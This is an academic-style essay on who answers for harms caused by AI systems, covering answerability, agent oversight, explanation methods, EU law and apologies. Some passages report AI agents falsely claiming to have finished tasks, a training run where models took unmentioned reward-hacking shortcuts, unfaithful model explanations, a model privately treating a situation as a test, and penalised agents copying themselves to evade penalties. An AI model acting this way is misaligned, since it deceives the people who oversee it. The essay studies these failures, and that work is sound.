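In a version that philosophers would call symmetric overdetermination, an unexpected anomaly in Carol's software makes the car accelerate, and so does a combination of settings that Dan chose. Either alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan could each truthfully say that it would have happened without them, but if both excuses worked, nobody would have caused it. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in concluding that each is fully, but not solely, responsible.

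Pre-emption is different. Dan's settings made the car accelerate, but if they had not, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Only Dan caused the crash, so only Dan is answerable for it. This seems right about the crash, but a victim's family would surely want to question Carol too, because other cars may have the same backup system. Kiener can allow for this. He says of a similar example that someone who merely stood ready to cause a harm may be responsible for other things, and Carol could be answerable for the faulty backup.

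Kiener expects joint causation to be the most common pattern with AI. For example, Carol's software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted the car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

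The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that in such cases a person's responsibility is proportional to their causal contribution. Kiener accepts this but rejects Bernstein's reason for it, which is that people are responsible only for the part of an outcome that they cause. If it takes two assassins' bullets to kill a man, each assassin partly causes the whole death rather than causing part of it.

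Each person's share is also hard to work out. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol and Dan each contribute less to the foggy crash than to the one that either could have caused alone. If it means making a difference, they contribute more, because either could have prevented the foggy crash by acting differently. Kiener does not have to choose between these theories, since for him a person either is answerable or is not. Someone who contributed little may have a weaker duty to answer, and it may be fairer to ask others first, but she is still answerable.

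The obligation clause excludes few people. Everyone who develops or uses a self-driving car has a general obligation to guard against it hitting people, and most have more specific obligations too. Engineers have to build in fail-safes, testers have to try unusual conditions, and interface designers have to make warnings clear. Executives must not put sales before safety, and users must stay alert. Many people will therefore meet both clauses when an AI system causes harm, which is why Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility.

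The claimant's case resembles the foggy crash. The engineers let the model match people by name, and the manager let it stop payments without a human check. Neither choice alone would have stopped her payments.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener recognises that when many people are responsible for a harm, victims cannot in practice hold them all answerable, but that singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

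The unfairness is probably a smaller problem than the practical difficulty. Asking someone for her reasons burdens her much less than punishing her, and Kiener himself says it may be appropriate to start with those who contributed most. Baum and colleagues treat the order in which people should answer as a tractable question of governance. But a tester whose work affected a million decisions could not reply to everyone harmed by one of them, and if the claimant's rent is due on Friday, having forty people who each owe her an answer may help her no more than having none.

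Critics could also say that strict answerability is not really moral responsibility, or that a gap remains because nobody is to blame. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable way to demand answers from one another, it is unclear why they would still need blame, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This is plausible for the lorry driver, whose victim's family may have nothing more to ask of him. It is less plausible in Sparrow's example, where an aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The soldiers' families might hear a careful explanation from every engineer and officer involved and still think that something was missing.

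### Saying "I answer for this"

Somebody can shorten the list by volunteering to be answerable. The philosopher David Enoch thinks Williams's lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but can make himself responsible by an act of will, and ought to. Kiener has applied the idea to AI, arguing that suitably placed people can make themselves answerable for a harm simply by declaring that they are, even after the event.

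Kiener models this power on promising. The recipient of a promise gains some control over what the promiser must do, and can release the promiser from it. People who have suffered a harm have a similar interest in being owed an answer, because it lets them take an active part in what follows. Their interest alone does not create the duty, just as a man's wish for a freshly painted house does not oblige his neighbour to paint it, so someone has to take the duty on.

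Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier gone further, suggesting that a senior military commander should agree in advance, as a condition of holding the post, to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) cites Kiener's objection that the commander's agreement cannot make blame appropriate if she did nothing wrong, and is unnecessary if she did. Some laws punish people without proof of fault, but mainly for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike unlawful killing. An agreement to answer avoids this problem because it does not imply fault.

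A person who says "I answer for this" after a harm has happened can take on new duties by saying so. If Carol was involved in a crash, her declaration can commit her to meeting the victims, telling them what she did and taking their questions. It creates her duty to answer, but her connection to the harm must already exist, which is why the same declaration from a stranger would sound absurd or even insulting. Enoch and Kiener both require such a connection. For Enoch, the harm must lie in the "penumbra" of a person's agency, close to what she did though outside her control. Kiener requires her to have been involved in developing or using the system.

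Kiener's theory of abundance makes the power less mysterious. If Carol was already strictly answerable, she gives the victims permission to single her out rather than creating responsibility from nothing. They then do her no injustice when they question her and not the other engineers. This eases both sides of the dilemma, as long as the others do not take her offer as permission to keep quiet, since nothing in Kiener's account releases them from answering.

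A declaration of responsibility helps the claimant only as far as the speaker can act on it. The helpline operator could sincerely say "I answer for this", but he would have nothing to tell her and no power to help. The manager who chose the model is better placed, because she can give her own reasons instead of guessing at someone else's. She would also need access to the logs and the contractor's staff, permission from the agency to admit a mistake, and authority to correct the decision and change whatever went wrong, but she would not need to understand the model's weights.

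The offer must also be voluntary. If an agency pressed the operator into making it, the agency would turn him into one of Elish's moral crumple zones. Since nobody has to volunteer, declarations alone will leave some victims without an answer. An organisation could address this by making answerability a condition of a senior post. That is fairer than the commander's bargain because the holder agrees only to give answers, although in a large benefits system she might have to give thousands.

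### When someone ought to step forward

It does not follow that someone should step forward after every harm. Da Silva says that a person fills a gap when she is not fully responsible for a harm but does some of what a fully responsible person would have to do, such as apologising or paying compensation. He proposes that somebody should do this only if six conditions hold:

- The harm, or the threat of it, is more than trivial.
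- The gap is unavoidable, or there is good reason to let it arise.
- Somebody can still do something about the harm.
- Doing so would achieve something that holding people responsible is meant to achieve.
- There is a particular person or body that others can fairly call on.
- No acceptable alternative would achieve the same thing.

Da Silva illustrates the conditions with invented cases. In one, a pricing program occasionally overcharges people by up to a dollar for a film rental, and refunding them would cost more than it was worth. In another, a variant of Matthias's lung cancer system greatly improves patients' lives, and Da Silva thinks it would be a mistake to give it up just to avoid a responsibility gap for its false alarms.

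Da Silva also thinks it would be unjust to make one developer bear the cost of every false alarm when so many people benefit. In a harsher variant, a licensing scheme requires someone to accept responsibility for a medical tool's errors. A lottery picks the team that must name this person, and the team votes for its least popular member, who did little of the work. The victims would then know who was officially responsible, but he could tell them almost nothing. Da Silva prefers a no-fault scheme, which compensates patients without holding any individual responsible.

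The condition about avoidability is the least helpful. Many gaps arise because an organisation was careless about keeping records or assigning duties, and could have been avoided. Read strictly, the condition rules out filling these gaps, which would penalise the victims of the worst-run organisations. Da Silva notices the problem and replies that such a gap is unavoidable in the sense that it has already occurred. But that is true of every gap once someone has been harmed, so the condition can guide only decisions made before the harm.

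The condition about alternatives gives different results for explanation, apology and repair. A compensation fund could pay the claimant's rent, so she may not need anyone at the agency to volunteer for that part of repair. But the fund could not tell her why the agency relied on the model, and a payment from it would not be an apology. For an explanation or an apology, she needs a particular person, or at least a particular organisation.

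### Answering for an agent's instructions

AI agents make it harder to say what that person should answer for, because they take so many small steps without asking anyone. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research group head who lets an agent manage her correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining minor requests. If she approved every step, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only checked the overall pattern occasionally, she might be too late to prevent harm.

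They propose that she should oversee the agent mainly by writing what they call a normative agenda, which states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. If something goes wrong, she has to answer for whether the agenda was adequate to her role and whether she inspected the agent's actions and revised the agenda often enough. She need not have foreseen the particular message that did the damage.

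Suppose the agent keeps declining one student's requests for supervision. The student can ask the group leader why, even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed each request. She might justify the pattern by showing that urgent commitments properly came first. Or she might admit that the agenda should have treated supervision differently, but excuse herself because she could not reasonably have known this. If she can do neither, she may be open to blame. If her agenda was sound and the software failed to follow it, the company that supplied the agent must answer for the failure. Sometimes the group leader and the company are both fully answerable for the same harm.

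The proposal gives people something definite to answer for, but it depends on honest inspection. Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and logs can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. They cite a live test in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, so even a diligent supervisor could be working from false records. They argue that people should not yet deploy a high-risk agent if they cannot oversee it properly.

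The account covers one person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out supervision by organisations or by several people together, and agents that negotiate with one another, so it would need more work before it applied to a benefits agency. An agency could still use the main idea by naming the official who approves the model's instructions and recording her reasons.

### Whether there was a gap to fill

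Some philosophers think there is no accountability gap. Daniel Tigard argues that the ways people hold one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to accommodate new technology. For example, it may be fitting to ask someone for her reasons even when resentment would be out of place.

Oimann and Tollon trace the disagreement back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment". Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that it is right to hold someone responsible because she already is responsible, thanks to capacities such as control. Strawson reversed the order, arguing that resentment and similar attitudes make people responsible. Sparrow, who believes in gaps, and Johannes Himmelreich, who is sceptical of them, both treat responsibility as depending on capacities. Himmelreich argues, for example, that a commander who cannot control what an autonomous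 weapon does can still control the risk of harm. Tigard follows Strawson. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who follows Strawson and also believes in gaps, and they think the two sides make little progress because they mean different things by "gap".

This diagnosis explains the stalemate better than it resolves it. If responsibility depended only on what people do, an agency could escape it by making sure that nobody ever got through to hold it responsible. Strawson's followers avoid this by asking whether a response is fitting, whether or not anyone makes it. They then have to say what makes it fitting to ask the manager for her reasons, and Kiener's two clauses are one possible answer. Kiener does not fit neatly on either side, because his clauses apply whatever the local practices are, but much of his evidence for them is how people would react to a driver who shrugs.

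Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), accept that there is a gap but think most writers have misidentified its source. They argue that limited knowledge and control cannot be what distinguishes AI, because cognitive science shows that people have similar trouble knowing and controlling their own actions. They locate the gap in an imbalance of vulnerability between human beings and systems that include AI. The claimant could lose her home because of the model's score, but her anger cannot harm the model. A named manager would restore some of the balance, because the manager would have to face the person she harmed.

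Other accounts spread responsibility more widely. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention Goetze's, which is based on vicarious responsibility, the responsibility a person can have for what someone or something else has done. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that being responsible means being ready to justify one's conduct to everyone it affects, and that people share this task. She draws on Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all members of a society are jointly responsible for noticing its problems and making sure someone deals with them. She also draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued that people who take part in unjust social processes share responsibility for them even when nobody is individually liable. These arguments give citizens good reasons to press for better rules on automated benefits. But they do not help the claimant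 decide whom to call, because they add the whole public to an already too long list of people who might be responsible.

### Companies and machines as answerers

An organisation might be able to answer for a decision when its members cannot. In a case that Da Silva takes from Philip Pettit, a university grants tenure only to candidates who are excellent on every criterion. Suppose there are three criteria and three committee members, and each member doubts the candidate on a different criterion. All three vote against her, though two of the three think she is excellent on any given criterion. Each member can defend her own vote, but none can explain why the committee rejected someone it would have approved on every criterion. Pettit and Da Silva both think somebody should be accountable for the decision.

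Pettit and Christian List argue that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right and bear responsibility as one. Such a group needs a structure, rules and goals. A benefits agency has all of these, but a few programmers who each build part of a tool in someone's garage may not.

Even a company that qualifies can do only some of what a victim needs. It can pay compensation, as Air Canada did, but it cannot experience punishment as a person does. It also has to give its reasons through someone. Da Silva points out that a new chief executive may not know why her predecessor acted as he did, or may never be able to explain the result of an opaque system. On Kiener's view, she could still explain why the company kept using a system it could not explain, which is often more useful to know. An organisation that expects to answer in this way has to write down its reasons before the people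 who know them leave.

List has also considered whether AI systems could be responsible in the way that groups are. Da Silva reports List's warning that a convenient place to put responsibility is not necessarily a suitable one. Where an AI system cannot bear responsibility, List's second-best solution is for someone to accept strict liability before it goes on the market. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), current tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, treats every AI system as an object that cannot be legally responsible for anything.

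Practitioners interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) were sceptical of holding an AI agent accountable, for practical reasons. An engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". The study concludes that such accountability is "conceptually incomplete", because the agent cannot understand or experience the consequences.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent without being conscious, but that the systems of the time were not moral agents because they lacked mental states and moral understanding. AI has become far more capable since then, though better performance on tasks does not by itself show that a system has mental states or moral understanding. Semler also separates the capacity to act wrongly from the capacity to be responsible for it. A machine with only the first could wrong someone without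 being able to answer for it, and she thinks this distinction helps to identify genuine responsibility gaps.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would set such questions aside and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful. A court could then penalise an AI agent without deciding whether it was conscious. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. An AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers might outlive its owner and then harm someone. Leibo and colleagues suggest that such agents should register and hold money or insurance to cover damage, and that courts should be able to seize their funds or shut them down. They acknowledge that a penalised agent might copy itself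 and return under another name, so the system would need identities that agents could not easily discard.

The law could require every agent to have a human or corporate owner. Leibo and colleagues object that owners can die or disappear, and that those who remain may say they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. The point about missing owners is good, but the excuse about control is weaker, because an owner who put the agent to work and had an obligation to guard against the harm would be strictly answerable whether or not she controlled the agent.

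A registered agent could therefore help with repair when no owner can be found. But seizing its funds would not explain its decision or the choice to let it decide, just as selling a ship does not explain to creditors why it sank their cargo. Whether an agent could apologise is a separate question. The benefits agency, in any case, can be found. If its model became a legal person, the agency could blame the model, much as Air Canada seemed to want to do with its chatbot, and the claimant would have another party to deal with.

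## Explaining an automated decision to the person it harmed

If the manager at the benefits agency agreed to answer, she could give the claimant a full record of how the model calculated the claimant's score, but the claimant might still feel that nobody had explained anything. A simpler hypothetical case, a refused loan, shows why.

A bank's model starts every applicant at 500 points. It adds 3 points for every €1,000 of annual income and 5 for every year at the current address. It deducts 3 points for each 1% of income spent on debt repayments and 40 for each missed payment in the past two years. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 530. One applicant earns €30,000, moved to his current address a year ago, spends 20% of his income on debt repayments and missed one payment in the past two years. His score is 500 + 90 + 5 − 60 − 40 = 495, so the bank refuses him.

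### Causes and reasons

Suppose a bank refuses a man a loan because of a credit score that counts a recent move against him. The sum that produced the score is a complete causal explanation of it. It shows which facts about him changed the score and by how much, and he could use the same formula to work out anybody else's score. But it does not show why a recent move is a good reason to refuse someone a loan. For that he needs a justification, meaning the bank's reasons for thinking it should decide this way. The bank might say that, in the past, people who had recently moved were more likely to default. He could reply that he moved to look after his mother, or that the rule penalises tenants, whose landlords can make them leave. Neither reply is an objection to the sum, because the arithmetic is correct.

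The bank could also give him good reasons for lending cautiously without mentioning the missed payment on his record, which may be an error. He needs to know both why the bank lends cautiously and what counted against him.

Evidence that a fact predicts default only partly justifies using that fact in a lending decision. European car insurers used to charge young women less than young men because they had fewer serious accidents. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the EU Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer set premiums by sex, even if the statistics were accurate.

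### What explanation methods let an applicant do

Nobody can read a neural network's weights the way anyone can check a sum like the bank's, so engineers usually explain its individual outputs afterwards. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these post-hoc explanations with transparent models, which a person can work through step by step.

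One common method, feature attribution, divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the facts in his file. Suppose that applicants on average earn €35,000, spend 15% of it on debts, have 0.25 missed payments and have lived at the same address for six years. A file with these average values scores 580, 85 points more than the man's. His missed payment accounts for 30 of those points, his recent move for 25, and his income and debts for 15 each.

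In a more complex model, one fact may matter only in combination with another. Many engineers then use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings. A program starts with the average file and replaces its values with the man's own, one at a time, recording how far each replacement moves the score. It then averages each value's effect over every possible order of replacement. Another technique, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of his file, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.

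The share of the difference attributed to each factor depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with. If it compared him only with people who had also moved a year ago, his address would account for none of the difference, although the model and the refusal would be the same. Attributions can also mislead him about what to do. He was 35 points short, and deleting the missed payment would give him 40 points and the loan. But because the attribution assigns only 30 points to the missed payment, he might think disputing it is pointless.

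A counterfactual explanation is more practical, because it describes a change to his file that would have reversed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that a program should search for an altered file x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the score he needs, and d measures how far apart the two files are. The first term favours files that reach the required score, and the second favours files close to the real one. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the score. For this applicant, changing one fact at a time gives four answers:

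| Change that would have won him the loan | What he can do with the information |
|---|---|
| No missed payment (535 points) | Correct the record, if it is wrong |
| Debts at 8% of income (531 points) | Adapt, by paying them down before he reapplies |
| Income of €42,000 (531 points) | Adapt, if he can find better-paid work |
| Eight years at his address (530 points) | Contest the rule, since otherwise he can only wait |

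The answer he gets depends on how the programmer measures distance and which results the bank passes on. If the bank mentions only his debts, he may spend a year paying them off without learning about a missed payment wrongly attributed to him. The bank may also have replaced the model by then. Lima and colleagues argue that such explanations can give people a false impression of control and make a refusal look like their own fault, which designers could exploit to escape blame. They also cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart's criticism that counterfactuals can overlook that people cannot change some social categories. A woman who learns that she would have got the loan as a man has nothing she can change to qualify, though she has strong grounds for a complaint.

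Either method would point the benefit claimant to earnings that she never had, and she would see the mistake at once. But it would explain only the score, so she would still need the agency's records to learn how another person's earnings got into her file.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes ADELE, a pilot system that helps Italian and Bulgarian judges analyse case law and predict outcomes. ADELE gives users a general account of how it works but cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction. A litigant could use the general account to argue that the court should not rely on ADELE at all, but not to show that it had made an error in her case.

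### When a model writes its own reasons

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, but those reasons are faithful only if they describe what actually produced the output. INACIA, a Brazilian system that Metikoš and van Domselaar also describe, uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law, and its instructions require specific reasons for each result. Such reasons may read like the justification the loan applicant wanted, but a model could recommend refusing him because of his surname and then generate a sensible paragraph about his debts.

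Researchers test whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer by planting a cue and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample multiple-choice questions whose answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

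Training can make stated reasons less faithful. Google found an example during safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. These shortcuts, or "reward hacks", earn a high score without doing the task as intended. According to the model's safety card, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of the shortcuts themselves became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

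Google did not use that run for any released model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But a bank could make a similar mistake by training a model to stop giving embarrassing reasons for refusals. The model might go on recommending the same refusals and give more respectable reasons for them.

Besides reading a model's written reasons, researchers can examine its internal workings. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.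 Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model learns to describe a pattern of activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the pattern from those words. A good reconstruction shows that the description carried information about the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test, though the model had not written this. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

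In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier failures came largely from flawed designs and weak tools. If he is right, a bank might one day be able to explain completely what caused a neural network's output. That explanation would be a much larger version of the loan applicant's sum, and the bank would still have to say why those causes were good reasons for its decision.

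How much an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters depends on what the applicant suspects. If a loan officer checks the model's stated reasons against the file and defends them as her own, they could justify the refusal even if the model reached it in some other way. But if the applicant suspects that his surname counted against him, even good reasons do not rule that out. The bank can test for it by changing the name and running the file again, without examining the model's weights.

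### Whether people have a right to an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for such a right based on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. People often cannot avoid the institutions that have power over them. If they do not know the rules or how the rules applied to them, they cannot plan beforehand or object afterwards. Vredenburgh concludes that they have a right to rule-level explanations, both causal and normative. The bank would therefore have to tell the applicant its rule about recent moves, how the rule affected him and why it has the rule, but not the history of every weight in a network.

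Mark Coeckelbergh's 2020 paper on AI and responsibility starts from the relationship between the person who acts and the person affected, whom he calls the responsibility "patient". He argues that explainability matters because it enables a doctor or an official to answer the person affected. On this view, even a technically perfect explanation is inadequate if that person cannot use it.

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) focuses first on what the decision-maker needs to know. Baum and colleagues imagine a company whose hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last, perhaps because of her race and sex. If the system rejects her automatically and nobody could have foreseen its bias, there may be no one to blame. They therefore argue that a human, such as the personnel manager Herbert, should often make the decision.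 But Herbert also needs to know the reasons for the system's recommendation. Without them, he might be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her.

The need is clearest when Herbert and the system disagree. He may know something that, combined with the system's information, would show its recommendation to be terrible, but he cannot combine them without knowing what the system relied on. Baum and colleagues add that someone who can be blamed has an incentive to be careful. This helps April indirectly, by giving her a person she can hold responsible. It does not by itself require Herbert to tell her anything, so the argument needs something like Vredenburgh's or Coeckelbergh's to complete it.

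In *No Right to an Explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that no such right exists in most cases, because the most plausible and popular versions of it are either superfluous or impossible to fulfil. For example, a loan applicant who needs to remove a missed payment recorded in error may not need an explanation if he has a right to see and correct his data. If he wants the true reasons for a neural network's decision, perhaps nobody can supply them.

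The first half of the dilemma works for errors in a file but not for bad rules, because the applicant would never learn from his own data that the bank counts recent moves against people. The second half applies to the network's workings, but people at the bank chose the model and the facts it could use, and they can explain why.

The bioethicist Alex John London raised a different worry in a 2019 article on black-box medicine. If doctors insist on systems they can explain, they may have to give up more accurate ones, and patients will suffer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs worked was enough to justify prescribing them, and London would ask for the same kind of evidence about a diagnostic system.

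His argument is persuasive where doctor and patient both want a correct diagnosis and a second test can settle a doubtful one. A bank and a loan applicant have different interests, and proof that a model reduces the bank's losses gives the applicant little reason to accept the bank's refusal. Explainable models also need not be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for well-structured data such as credit records, models that people can read often perform about as well as black boxes.

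John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard, demanding more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, whose minds are also opaque. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A caseworker's stated reasons for a decision may be no closer to its real causes than a language model's.

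A caseworker's stated reason may also hide the real cause of his decision. But giving a reason commits him to it, so the claimant can ask whether he applied it to her neighbour too, and his superior can overrule him if he did not. A faulty model may also affect everyone whose file it scores, while a prejudiced caseworker affects only his own cases. And rerunning a model with one fact changed is much easier than repeating an interview with an official who remembers the first one. Algorithms may deserve the stricter standard partly because it is easier to apply to them.

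The strength of the right also depends on why it matters that people can contest decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare several theories of procedural justice. On a utilitarian theory, a challenge is valuable because it corrects errors, so the bank could skip the explanation if it had a cheaper way to find them. On theories based on dignity or relationships, a challenge also matters because allowing it respects the person who makes it, whether or not she wins. Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that a relational approach could protect litigants best, because it considers whether they can use the right in practice. The utilitarian approach might satisfy the loan applicant if his only complaint were a wrongly recorded missed payment, but it would give him much less if he wanted the bank to defend its rule about people who move.

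### What a claimant can obtain under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 allows organisations to fully automate decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 entitles the person to a copy of their data, any available information about its source and, for these automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

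A lender might try to avoid these duties by having an employee sign each refusal. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A loan applicant may therefore be able to demand an explanation from the credit agency as well as the lender.

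In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found the customer's credit insufficient. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that the Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works, and said that its main purpose is to let people contest the result.

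Under the judgment, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. It cannot simply send her a complex formula. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If the organisation claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she can see.

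The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible story that a person or model makes up afterwards. But the right is mainly to a causal explanation. A lender could tell the loan applicant that a longer stay at his address would have changed the result, and still not defend the rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. It gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the deployer, the organisation that used the system. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. It applies if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

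Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. That summer the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes only gave Brussels more time. Whether the postponement covers Article 86 is arguable, because the article is in a separate chapter on monitoring and market surveillance but depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A claimant could cite it now, but she would be safer not to rely on it before December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, expects the whole Act to be in effect in 2028.

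If the benefit claimant lives in the EU, she should write to the agency, which is normally responsible for how it uses her data even if a contractor built the model. The agency usually has a month to reply and can take two more months if the request is complex. She can ask for her file, the source of the earnings in it and an explanation of how the model used them, and she can require the agency to correct her data. Because the earnings belong to someone else, the agency may have to withhold details that identify that person, but it can still tell her that the figures are not hers. If it does not cooperate, she can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court.

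She may not have the right to make a human reconsider the decision. The GDPR guarantees that right when an automated decision relies on a contract or consent, but a public agency would normally rely on a national law, which sets its own safeguards. If the agency can show that an official genuinely weighed her case, she may also lose the GDPR right to an explanation of the model's logic. Until Article 86 clearly applies, she would then depend on her country's administrative law for the official's reasons. She would still have the right to see her data, and would probably notice someone else's earnings in it first.

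## Who can apologise for a machine's mistake

Suppose the claimant finds the other person's earnings in her file, and the benefits agency accepts that its model confused the two of them. Someone should apologise to her. The agency's chatbot could do it within seconds, a press officer could do it for the contractor that built the model, or the manager who approved the model could write to her. Even if the words were the same, she would have reason to take the apology differently depending on who made it.

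### What an apology adds to an explanation

The philosopher J. L. Austin gave "I apologise" as an example of a performative utterance, which does something instead of describing it. When an umpire calls a player out, the player is out, but a spectator who shouts the same word changes nothing. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) use Austin's idea in *Chatbot apologies* to distinguish apologies from assertions. The truth of an assertion doesn't depend on who makes it, so the claimant could learn from a neighbour that the agency confused two people. The neighbour could not apologise for the mistake, though, because he has no standing to accept the blame.

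An apology also gives up the usual defences. Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, sets out a standard classification of how people account for their conduct. Someone who denies a charge says she did not do it. Someone who justifies herself admits the act but says it was right, and someone who makes an excuse admits it was wrong but says she was not responsible. Someone who apologises admits that she did it, that it was wrong and that she was responsible. The agency would be making an excuse if it wrote that no one could have foreseen such a combination of records, even if the letter began with "sorry".

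The concession matters because it recognises the claimant as someone who can make demands. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. A man is standing on your foot. You can tell him to move without persuading him that the world would be better if he did, and he respects your standing by moving and, usually, by apologising sincerely. They argue that an insincere apology is an attempt to placate or manage you. A woman who nearly lost her home would probably see a letter regretting "any inconvenience" that way.

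### Twelve features and three speakers

In his book *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of the fullest kind of apology, which he calls a categorical apology. He offers them as a benchmark, so an apology can lack several and still be genuine. A bank's recorded message apologising to callers for the delay is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues call this a rote apology and point out that it acknowledges the delay and reaches the caller, but has almost none of the other features.

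Here are Smith's features, grouped by subject and applied to the claimant's case:

| Features of a categorical apology | Agency's chatbot | Contractor's spokesperson | Official who approved the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out the facts, names each harm and identifies the moral principles that made it wrong | Yes, if it has the records | Yes, if the company releases the facts | Yes, if she can see the logs |
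| Accepts responsibility, with the standing to do so | No | On the company's behalf, if it has agreed to this | Yes, for her own decisions |
| Shares those principles with the victim, recognises her as a moral agent and reaches her | Reaches her, but no more | Yes, if he writes to her and not only to the press | Yes |
| Regrets the wrong unconditionally, has sincere intentions and feels suitable emotions | No | He may feel sympathy, but the regret has to be the company's | Yes, unless she would do the same again |
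| Commits to reform and redress | Only as far as its software allows | Yes, if the company authorises it | Yes, for whatever she controls |

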